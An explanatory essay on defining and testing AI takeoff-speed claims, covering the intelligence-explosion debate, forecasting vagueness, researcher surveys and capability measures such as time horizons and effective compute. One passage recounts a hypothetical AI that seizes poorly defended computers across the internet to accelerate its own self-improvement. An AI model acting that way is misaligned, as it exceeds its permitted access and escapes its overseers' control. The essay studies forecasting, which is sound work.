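# How to specify and test an AI takeoff timeline: what a claim of "six weeks" needs

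## What a takeoff timeline claims, and where "six weeks" came from

An AI takeoff timeline is an estimate of how long AI will take to get from one level of ability to a much higher one, usually from near human level to far beyond it. The length determines how much time companies, governments and everyone else would have to notice the change and respond. Estimates range from minutes to centuries, partly because people disagree about how AI research works and partly because they are timing different things.

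The "six weeks" figure comes from the comments on a fundraising appeal. In late 2010, Edwin Evans and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, offered to match donations to the Singularity Institute, a Californian nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI published the appeal as *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* (2010). Kaj Sotala, a former visiting fellow at the institute, copied it to LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, as *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* (2010). The appeal raised the prospect of an "intelligence explosion", in which intelligent systems design still more sophisticated successors.

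Most of the commenters talked about money, but a few argued about the explosion itself. One of them, Tim Tyler, asked how anybody could put a probability on something so loosely described. Another commenter wrote reluctantly that, for an outside estimate, "6 weeks should probably be a decent estimate". Tyler asked when the six weeks would start. Machine intelligence had been on the rise since the 1950s, he wrote, and already beat people in many domains. To interpret the estimate, we need to know when the six weeks start, when they end, and what is supposed to happen in between.

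Tyler had already raised this question in December 2008, when a commenter on Overcoming Bias, the blog LessWrong grew out of, called six months an unlikely upper limit for takeoff. He replied that people had been using AI for over fifty years and asked what the other side was waiting for before starting the clock. He made the point again in his essay *How Quickly Will Machine Intelligence Take Off?*, arguing that development will not begin from a "seed" made only of machines. The seed will probably be an existing company full of people and tools that already improve one another, so there will be no obvious first day of self-improvement.

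The reply Tyler got on LessWrong was fair. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could play chess but could not plan a stock portfolio. People can do both because their intelligence is general. The six weeks referred to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work people can do, and nobody had built that in the 1950s or by 2010. Tyler's fifty years therefore don't count, because a timeline for general intelligence doesn't start with a chess program, however good it is.

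The reply doesn't say when the clock starts, though. Generality comes in degrees, and a system can be broad but unreliable, or broad but too expensive to use. If the test is literally to play chess and plan a portfolio, general-purpose language models passed it some years ago, and the six weeks are long over. Anyone who finds that conclusion silly has a stricter test in mind and needs to write it down. The reply also didn't clarify the middle or end of the period for Tyler.

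The number is also ambiguous because an "outside estimate" can be an upper limit, as in "two hours at the outside". On LessWrong it can also suggest the "outside view", a forecast based on how similar cases turned out. If takeoff took three days, the commenter would be right if six weeks was an upper limit but badly wrong if it was a forecast.

### The ideas behind the number

The idea of a takeoff rests on an argument that the British statistician I. J. Good published in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could do better still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this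 an "intelligence explosion". Instead of "ultraintelligence", later writers mostly use "superintelligence" to mean AI that is far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Good's argument doesn't establish how fast a takeoff would be. If each machine needs ten years to design and build the next one, because experiments are slow and chip factories take time to build, the takeoff could last a century. The same reasoning would hold if each round took a day and the takeoff ended within two weeks. To calculate a duration, someone has to specify how long each round takes, how much better each machine is than the last, and how many rounds it takes to reach the level that counts as the end.

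Good also wrote in the same paper that it was more probable than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but that doesn't tell us how long an intelligence explosion would last once it began. People often confuse the date with the duration, perhaps because "timeline" can mean either. Someone could expect AGI in 2090 and superintelligence a week later, or AGI next year followed by forty years of gradual improvement.

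A change in what AI can do is also different from a change in the world. Suppose that on day 42 of a takeoff, a company has a model on its own servers that outperforms every living scientist. Measured by ability, the takeoff is complete, but little has changed outside the company. Drug trials still take years, power stations still need permits and construction, and economic growth is about the same as in the previous quarter. Even if they agreed on every fact, a forecaster who meant ability would report a takeoff of 42 days, while one who meant economic output might report one of ten years.

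### How early authors stated speed

Tyler complained in the fundraiser thread that the best-known account of fast takeoff avoided anything quantifiable. He was right, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute researcher who wrote it, had made that choice deliberately. *Hard Takeoff* (2008) explains why he expected AI to "go FOOM". The word is a sound effect, and a commenter on another of his posts, *Recursion, Magic* (2008), compared it to a match tossed into an oven full of gas.

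Yudkowsky's argument starts from the difference between constant effort and effort that grows with its own results. If you buy a bond and spend the interest, your total earnings grow linearly, y = mt. If you reinvest the interest, growth depends on how much you already have, dy/dt = my, which gives the exponential curve y = e^(mt). He argued that human researchers improving computers are closer to the first case, since the brains doing the work stay the same, while an AI that rewrites its own methods of thinking is in the second case or a steeper one. He expected this self-improvement either to peter out, because improvements stop yielding further improvements, or to accelerate too fast for people to follow. He thought a gradual pace was very unlikely, because it would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate.

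The equation alone doesn't give a duration. The time needed to get from a starting level to a final one is T = ln(y_end / y_start) / m, so calculating it requires the growth rate m and both levels. If ability doubles every week, it increases 64-fold in six weeks, but whether that amounts to a takeoff depends on what y measures and what level counts as "superintelligent". Yudkowsky supplied none of the three inputs. He explained that real trajectories would contain jumps, bottlenecks and windfalls, and that the feedback would magnify every small irregularity, so he would "stick to qualitative predictions".

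The commenter Phil Goetz objected that someone who can't make quantitative predictions has no basis for saying that takeoff might last an hour or a day but not six months. Yudkowsky answered that these are separate tasks, just as predicting exactly where an asteroid will go is separate from estimating the size of the small window it must pass through to hit the Earth. He argued that the range of possible speeds is enormous and only a narrow part of it feels normal to humans, so a process with no special tie to human speeds will probably miss that part.

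That is a decent answer if the tie really is absent. Another comment in the same discussion argued that the tie exists, because people will do all the early work on the AI, possibly for many years, and even afterwards it will depend for a time on a human economy to build its parts. A later reader objected that m can take any value, with no sharp line between slow and fast, and asked why nobody tried to estimate it. Yudkowsky's argument makes extreme speeds more plausible than everyday experience suggests. But it gives no basis for choosing between six weeks and six hours, and it rules out six months only for a reader who already accepts that human bottlenecks disappear early.

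*Hard Takeoff* contains something close to a start condition. Yudkowsky expected the real acceleration when an AI understands the theory of AI well enough to rewrite the field's standard textbook. But he allowed that the system might reach that point through a cascade that began at a lower level of ability, and one of his examples shows how much the choice of starting point matters. He imagined an AI on a thousand processors that is improving itself so slowly that its planned changes would take another fifty years. It then seizes poorly defended computers across the internet and speeds up. This takeoff may last only days if measured from the seizure, but it may include years of slow progress if measured from when self-improvement begins.

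Nine days after that post, Yudkowsky specified that "fast" meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. He used "FOOM" to mean far smarter than anything else around and able to quickly deliver technology that would take humans decades. Six weeks fits within that range, which may be where the commenter in the fundraiser thread got it. Readers on LessWrong later pointed out that this definition of "FOOM" describes a level of ability more than a process, and that a system could reach that level slowly.

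*Hard Takeoff* was one post in a long argument with the economist Robin Hanson, which was later collected as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson argued that tools often help to improve other tools, but that the bursts of progress this causes usually run out quickly. No more than three in human history had been large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy substantially. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team invented the computer mouse in the 1960s and deliberately set out to build tools for building better tools. Engelbart understood earlier than almost anyone what computers could do, yet his team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. He therefore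 doubted that one small group, or one machine, would race ahead of everyone else.

Hanson also thought takeoff could be fast. In *Economics of the Singularity*, an essay from the same year, he looked at how much growth sped up after the arrival of farming and then of industry. He estimated that a similar jump would cut the world economy's doubling time from about fifteen years to between a week and a month. At those rates, six weeks of growth would multiply world output by about 2.6 to 64. So the two men disagreed less about how long takeoff would take than about where the growth would happen (in one project or across the whole economy) and what would trigger it. In *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson considered software copies of scanned human brains the most likely trigger. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, machine learning has since advanced much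 faster than brain uploading, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano took up the case for gradual takeoff, though he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs as slow if they last decades or centuries, moderate if they last months or years, and fast if they last minutes, hours or days. He separated the question of when a takeoff begins from how fast it is. In his definition, a takeoff starts when a machine reaches the human baseline, roughly the intellectual capacity of a representative adult with the information sources and tools of a developed country. It ends at strong superintelligence, a level vastly above the combined intellectual powers of present-day humanity. Between the two he marked a "crossover", the point after which the system's own work, rather than the work of others, drives most of its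 improvement.

This is a large improvement on "FOOM", and it answers each of Tyler's questions in outline, but it gives outside observers no way to tell whether any of these points has been reached. Nobody has a test for the combined intellect of humanity, for example. Six weeks also falls between Bostrom's classes, too long for "days" and barely long enough for "months", so even choosing between a fast takeoff and a moderate one would be a matter of taste.

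### The parts of a complete claim

Each of these authors supplied only some of what Tyler was asking for. A claim about takeoff duration has to specify seven things besides the number before other people can check it.

- The quantity that grows. It might be ability on some set of tasks, the pace of AI research, or economic output. Yudkowsky's y had no unit, while Hanson's was the size of the economy.
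- The start condition, in terms an observer could recognise when it happens. "When we have AGI" is a placeholder for one, and later authors have offered several stricter definitions of human-level AI.
- The end condition, equally recognisable. "Far smarter than us" needs a measured gap or a list of feats.
- The stages between them. Without any, nobody can tell in week three whether the process is on course, and a forecaster can't explain where the six weeks went.
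- Whose systems count. The best model inside one company may be months ahead of anything the public can use, so a clock that starts with the private model and stops with a public one measures secrecy along with progress.
- The conditions the forecast takes for granted, such as no war, no legally imposed pause and a steady supply of chips. Bostrom's interval has one built in, since it exists only if somebody builds a machine at the human baseline.
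- The probability, and what it attaches to. "Six weeks" could be a ceiling, a best guess or the middle of a wide range. The commenter's "probably" applied to whether the estimate was a decent one, which is some way short of a chance that takeoff lasts six weeks or less.

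## Why a bare duration cannot be judged

Decision analysts, who help organisations choose under uncertainty, look for gaps in a forecast by imagining a clairvoyant who knows every future fact but can't read the speaker's mind. A claim passes this clairvoyance test if the clairvoyant could say whether it came true without asking what the speaker meant. Carl Spetzler and Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein's *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (1975) explains the test using the price of wheat. "The price of wheat next year" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask which kind of wheat, on what day and at which exchange.

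This is a low bar, because the clairvoyant has perfect instruments and unlimited patience. If even she cannot judge a claim, no future evidence can settle it.

Someone who knew what every AI system will be able to do on every day of the century might still be unable to judge a claim that takeoff will take "six weeks." She could measure the time between any two days, but she wouldn't know which two days the claimant meant. Some futures would refute the claim on any sensible reading. For example, if AI took fifty years to get from roughly human level to somewhat above it, "six weeks" would be wrong. In less extreme futures, sensible readings disagree about whether the claim is true.

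### One history, eight durations

Suppose that in month 0, a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Forecasters call AI at this level an Automated Coder (AC). In month 9, the company's AI becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) place this threshold roughly at the point where a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

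Six weeks after that, the company has Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In month 15 it has superintelligence. The rest of the economy takes longer to change, and the first twelve-month period in which world output doubles ends in month 40.

| The clock starts with | and stops with TED-AI | and stops with superintelligence | and stops with the output doubling |
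|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (month 0) | 10½ months | 15 months | 40 months |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (month 9) | 6 weeks | 6 months | 31 months |
| TED-AI (month 10½) | – | 4½ months | 29½ months |

"Six weeks" is true on one of these eight readings. On others the answer is 6, 15 or 40 months, and the longest duration is nearly thirty times the shortest. The reading that makes the claim true ends when AI reaches the level of top human experts, before it far surpasses anyone. The people who worried about an intelligence explosion in 2010 mostly worried about what comes after that point. If the commenter meant the time from general human-level AI to superintelligence, the nearest entries are 4½ and 6 months, so his figure was too short by a factor of three or four.

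The table also leaves open when to stop counting. The year in which output doubled began in month 28, so someone who stops counting at the start of that year will report 28 months instead of 40. Secrecy can make a step look shorter too. If the company hides its SAR for a month but announces its TED-AI on the day it works, an outsider who relies on announcements will think the six-week step took about two weeks.

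With this many readings available, nearly every forecaster can claim to have been right. "Six weeks" and "half a year" both fit the middle row. "A bit over a year" fits the top row, and so does "three years or so" if the forecaster cares about the economy. These four forecasts are very different, but they all fit the same history if each forecaster picks the endpoints afterwards. That fit therefore gives us no reason to trust any of the four forecasters next time.

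The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts do rescue their forecasts in this way, even when they have much less room for it. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. They had to give numerical probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes, such as a country's growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same. On average, they did little better than giving every outcome an equal chance, and worse than simple statistical extrapolation. Many whose predictions failed said they had been almost right, or right but early. They also changed their minds less than they had earlier said they should if they turned out to be wrong.

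A speaker who predicts a duration without fixing when it starts can move the start afterward and still be right. If the start is fixed, "right but early" should be an admission of error, because a claim about duration is only about timing.

### "Probably" has the same problem

The commenter wrote that six weeks should "probably" be a decent estimate. Even if we knew the endpoints, we would have to guess how confident he was, and people are bad at judging confidence from words like that.

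Sherman Kent helped to run the CIA office that wrote America's national intelligence estimates. In 1951 the office wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked Kent what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65/35 in favour of an attack, which shocked the official, who had taken the phrase to mean something much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording with him. He recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that their odds ranged from 20/80 to 80/20, so they had approved the same sentence while disagreeing about whether an attack was likely.

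In the 1970s, Scott Barclay and colleagues tested this more systematically. They gave 23 NATO officers, all used to reading intelligence reports, a set of sentences that differed only in the probability phrase. The officers wrote down the percentage they inferred from each. They broadly agreed about "better than even" but disagreed widely about most of the others.

An official definition doesn't ensure that readers understand a term as intended. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "very likely" as a probability above 90%. In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World*, David Budescu and colleagues (2014) asked members of the public in 24 countries to interpret sentences from IPCC reports. The readers gave probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, though they came closer to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared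 next to the phrase.

Quantities can be as vague as probabilities. Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015) gives the example of Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, who said in 2007 that there was "no chance" of the iPhone getting any significant market share. By 2013 the iPhone had about 42% of the American smartphone market but only about 6% of mobile phone sales worldwide, and Ballmer had been talking about all mobile phones. Whether he was wrong depends on what counts as "significant". Ballmer was at least certain, and the iPhone's launch date was clear. A claim that takeoff will "probably" take six weeks defines neither the start nor the end of the period, and its probability is vague too.

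### Two descriptions of full automation, 69 years apart

A series of large surveys of AI researchers suggests that the exact wording of an endpoint matters a great deal, even if experts share a rough idea of "human-level AI".

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the survey asked about full automation in two ways. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every *occupation*. AI Impacts told both groups to consider only what would be feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

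The researchers fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. These dates should be close together, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

AI Impacts has run the survey four times, and the gap has appeared every time. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, covers the latest round, which had 1,580 respondents. The group ran that round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026.

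| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

A "takeoff" measured from the first date to the second would last 56 to 104 years, even though the two events are defined in nearly the same way.

The two questions differed by more than a single word, so that word may not explain all of the difference in answers. Grace and colleagues point out that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents who got the question about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon may make full automation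 seem further away. Some may also have pictured only physical work when they read "occupation", or have thought about adoption despite being told not to. The researchers don't know which explanation is right. The questions were carefully prepared, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes how the group refined them by having test respondents think aloud as they answered.

The format of the answer mattered even when the definition stayed the same. Half of the respondents gave the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The rest gave the chance of success by certain fixed years. For the question about tasks, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first group and 34 in the second. The journal version of the paper adds a third method, in which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked people how much of the distance to human level their field had covered since they joined it, and extrapolated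 to a median projection of 19 years. A clear definition lets us judge an answer later, but it doesn't guarantee that people have a stable answer to give.

The survey also contains something close to a question about takeoff duration. Respondents assumed that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than people, then estimated the chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions two years and thirty years later. The median answers were 10% and 60%. For a dramatic increase in the pace of technological progress worldwide, they were 20% and 80%. Between 2016 and 2023, the expected date of human-level AI moved a lot, but the only one of these medians to change was the 60%, which had been 50%.

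For that start and end, the survey limits support for "six weeks", because anyone who gives a 10% chance to a takeoff within two years can't consistently give more than 10% to one within six weeks. But the start is well above most definitions of AGI, and the clairvoyant would want to know how much better "vastly better" is. The people building the most advanced systems are also probably underrepresented among the respondents, because the leading companies publish less than they used to.

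### Looking for a bet

If two people really disagree about takeoff, they should be able to find some earlier event on which they would bet against each other. Yudkowsky, who expected an abrupt takeoff, and Christiano, who expected a gradual one, spent part of autumn 2021 looking for such an event, and it was surprisingly hard to find.

Christiano's existing test was whether world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within one year. Yudkowsky was happy to predict that it wouldn't, but he objected that the test misdescribed his view (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone, so there would be no boom to measure, and nobody would be left to pay him if he won the bet. Christiano suggested settling slightly earlier, for instance if the economy grew by 50% in a year after growing by less than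 10% the year before, though he admitted that waiting until just before the end was unsatisfying.

Bets on the nearer future were hard to set up because both men expected existing trends to continue for a while, so their forecasts for the next few years were similar. Christiano offered to bet on almost anything in AI, science or technology. They discussed the revenue from machine translation, romantic chatbots and self-driving cars, but didn't find a clear disagreement to bet on.

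Yudkowsky and Christiano finally found a testable disagreement in mathematics. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised at all if AI soon won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. When Christiano asked for a probability, Yudkowsky gave at least 16% by the end of 2025. Christiano started much lower and went up to 8% after looking at past problems and medal thresholds.

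Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) sets out the terms of a bet with Yudkowsky for credibility instead of money. If AI won gold at any olympiad from 2022 to 2025, Yudkowsky would gain one "bit" of credit, because he had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had (0.16 / 0.08 = 2). If it didn't, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome about 1.1 times the probability that Yudkowsky had (0.92 / 0.84).

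In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported gold-level scores. Each system solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42 points. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that the olympiad certified only Google's result. Yudkowsky won the bet, and a commenter under Christiano's post reported that Christiano had confirmed it.

Even this bet's terms were not fully settled. The two had switched between "by the end of 2025" and "before the 2025 olympiad", as Christiano acknowledged in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the same event. They had borrowed their definition from a challenge that also required the AI to be open source, a condition Yudkowsky rejected. Exam conditions matter too. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that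 a team's results can change dramatically if it gets more time, better tools or the chance to submit only its best attempts. Test conditions matter for nearly every milestone in a takeoff. "AI can do X" may become true months earlier for a company that spends a fortune on each attempt than for one that doesn't.

The result also taught us less about takeoff than a clear win might suggest. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder. Christiano had written in advance that a win for Yudkowsky might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, so the bet was relevant to their dispute. But he also thought it mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and it couldn't distinguish a six-week takeoff from a six-month one.

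So a claim can pass the clairvoyance test and still be nearly impossible to test in time to be useful. Christiano's criterion, for example, has a definite answer, but we would learn it very late. The olympiad bet was settled on time, though it mostly measured something else.

### Is "fast" good enough?

There are decent reasons to leave the number vague. Nobody has watched a takeoff, so an estimate of "43 days" would be falsely precise. An estimate can also depend more on how the question is asked than on what the respondent knows. Grace and colleagues cite an extreme case in which Karger and colleagues asked college graduates about the risk to humanity from AI in different ways and got answers nearly six orders of magnitude apart.

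A government also may not need much precision. If passing a law takes a year, the law has to exist before takeoff starts, whether takeoff lasts six weeks or six months. On this view, the commenter used "six weeks" only as a vivid way to say "too fast to react to", and in the invented history that warning would have been sound even on readings where six weeks was wrong.

But a rough word guides action only if the person who acts on it understands it as the speaker did. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the CIA's plan to land Cuban exiles in Cuba had a "fair chance" of success. The officer who chose the phrase later said that he had meant odds of three to one against. Kennedy never saw those odds, and he approved the landing at the Bay of Pigs, which failed within three days. A legislator may likewise take "fast" to mean "within one parliament", while an engineer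 may take it to mean "before the next training run finishes".

There is also evidence that the detail in numerical forecasts is often informative. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Jeffrey Friedman, Tetlock and colleagues rounded 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament into the broad categories that ordinary probability phrases suggest. Rounding made the forecasts consistently less accurate.

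The benefit for takeoff is probably smaller, because those forecasters got regular feedback on questions that mostly resolved within months. AI Impacts treats its respondents' numbers as rough estimates. It adds that policymakers act on guesses about the future whether or not anyone writes them down.

The objection therefore counts against giving a very precise number, but not against saying when the clock starts and stops. A forecaster can define the two events exactly and still give a wide range for the time between them. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* does this for what it calls the "diffusion gap", the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. It gives a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. The clairvoyant would still have a question or two, such as how to count jobs, but she would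 be close to an answer. She couldn't judge "six weeks", although the number is much more precise, because she can't tell which interval it measures.

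## Choosing the quantity that is supposed to grow

Forecasters can now replace the y in Yudkowsky's growth equation with quantities that people measure or estimate: the length of the tasks an AI can complete, its combined score on many tests, the computation that went into it (adjusted for better methods), or how much it speeds up the people who build AI. All four have been rising at very different rates, but part of the difference comes only from how people number the scales.

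### Time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates them by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

To find it, METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do self-contained tasks as quickly as they can. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length, so one very slow worker doesn't dominate. METR then runs an AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve for the probability of success, P, on a task that takes a person time t:

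P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon is not how long an AI can work alone, because agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). By May 2026 METR was warning that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its tasks. METR published its next round of results that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR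 had added far longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

The horizon's estimated doubling time depends on the start date and the set of tasks. METR put it at 196 days for 2019 to 2025, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models were mostly the same. The horizon estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and the one for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

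The human times are also uncertain. People had timed only 5 of the larger set's 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and METR estimated the rest. In March, METR (2026) suggested that correcting for errors in task lengths might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out a reduction of 0% to 60%. This uncertainty seems to matter less for the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertain human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, although the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

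A tenfold increase in time horizon also doesn't always mean the same amount of improvement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily for longer ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are so contrived, and the sample of people timed on them so small and biased, that the results tell us almost nothing about AI replacing workers. Data from inside AI companies partly support him. Naam estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's data gave figures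 33 and 41 times as high. METR's paid testers are new to each task, so they take longer than an expert who knows the code, but Naam estimates that this accounts for at most a factor of ten.

"Almost nothing" is still an overstatement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, up from 23% in March. So the horizon has been growing in real work too, though from a much lower level and, according to Naam, more slowly.

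### A single score from many tests

Most benchmarks (standard tests for AI) don't stay useful for long. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the usual cycle: models learn to ace a test almost as soon as it appears, someone writes a harder one, and nobody can compare the scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, connects the tests by a method borrowed from exam statistics. Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. Epoch looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores:

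expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as a chain of other models and tests connects them.

The formula fixes only relative positions. If you add 100 to every ability and every difficulty, the expected scores stay the same. Someone therefore has to choose a zero and a unit, just as the Celsius scale was defined by the freezing and boiling points of water. Epoch uses two models as reference points, called anchors, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The 20 points between them correspond to models released thirteen and a half months apart. Anybody can check the anchors as long as both models remain available.

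Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest score in Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, at 162.5 (90% interval 159.3 to 165.8). The best scores had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Models without this ability had improved by 6 points a year.

Anchors don't help once the tests become too easy. Two models that answer every question correctly get the same score however far apart their abilities are, and the formula can't estimate either ability, because it gives 100% only for infinite ability. A harder test fixes this, but only if some models get middling scores on both tests. Those scores are needed to link the new test to the anchors.

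METR has the same problem, since it needs tasks that a model fails to find where success drops to 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so the estimate of its time horizon was 12 hours with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Broken tasks also distort the estimate. METR (2026) explained in a January note on the measure's limits that if 2% of the tasks are broken, a perfect model scores 98% and its measured 99% time horizon is zero.

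The ECI covers more subjects than METR's software tasks, but you can't work out from a score of 162 what a model can do. Like those tasks, the ECI is biased towards work that is easy to mark. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, a job that takes judgment, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

### Effective compute

Effective compute is the amount of computation used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in methods. It measures what goes into the model rather than how the model performs. Suppose a company trains this year's model with ten times as much computation as last year's, using methods that need only a third as much for the same result. Effective compute has risen 30-fold, because matching the new model with the old methods would have taken 30 times as much computation as last year's training run.

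*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, better methods alone would have multiplied effective compute by about 2.8 a year. Outsiders have no good current estimate of this rate for the leading models, because the companies rarely publish how much computation they use or what they have changed.

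Model-builders still like effective compute. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, use it as the underlying scale in their forecasting model at the AI Futures Project. They estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need, and the model simulates when a company will reach that amount.

Efficiency also has a simple link to the amount of research that AI can do. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives it as L = C × A, where L is AI labour, C is the computation available for research and A is the AI's computational efficiency. If an AI already does research as well as a person, doubling its efficiency lets a company run twice as many copies on the same chips. Measuring efficiency avoids having to measure intelligence, but Ord points out that the result is an explosion of efficiency or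 labour, and the AIs need not be any smarter.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, suggest that effective compute could grow by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. It is much less clear what that growth would enable AI systems to do. Much recent progress has come from training that rewards answers a computer can check, and Ord doubts that even unlimited effective compute would make current systems good at work where nobody has a clear way to grade the answers.

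The adjustment for better methods can also vary with model size. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, raises the possibility that some methods help only in very large training runs. The threefold saving in the example might then be twofold for a small model and tenfold for a large one, so a claim about effective compute has to specify the model size used for the comparison.

### How much faster researchers work

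The AI Futures Project used to set its threshold for an Automated Coder by time horizon alone. Nobody knew which horizon to choose, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The forecast could also fall anywhere from 2028 to 2050 depending on one setting, which controlled how much faster than exponentially the horizon would grow. Lifland and colleagues now prefer "coding uplift", which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work because of AI.

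Estimates of the current uplift range widely. A METR experiment found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees gave an average of 4 in an April 2026 survey, which was probably an overestimate. The median estimate of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, was 2 in August.

He then extrapolated uplift minus one, because an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. He assumed that this excess doubles every five months and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. This simple calculation gives a date of May 2028.

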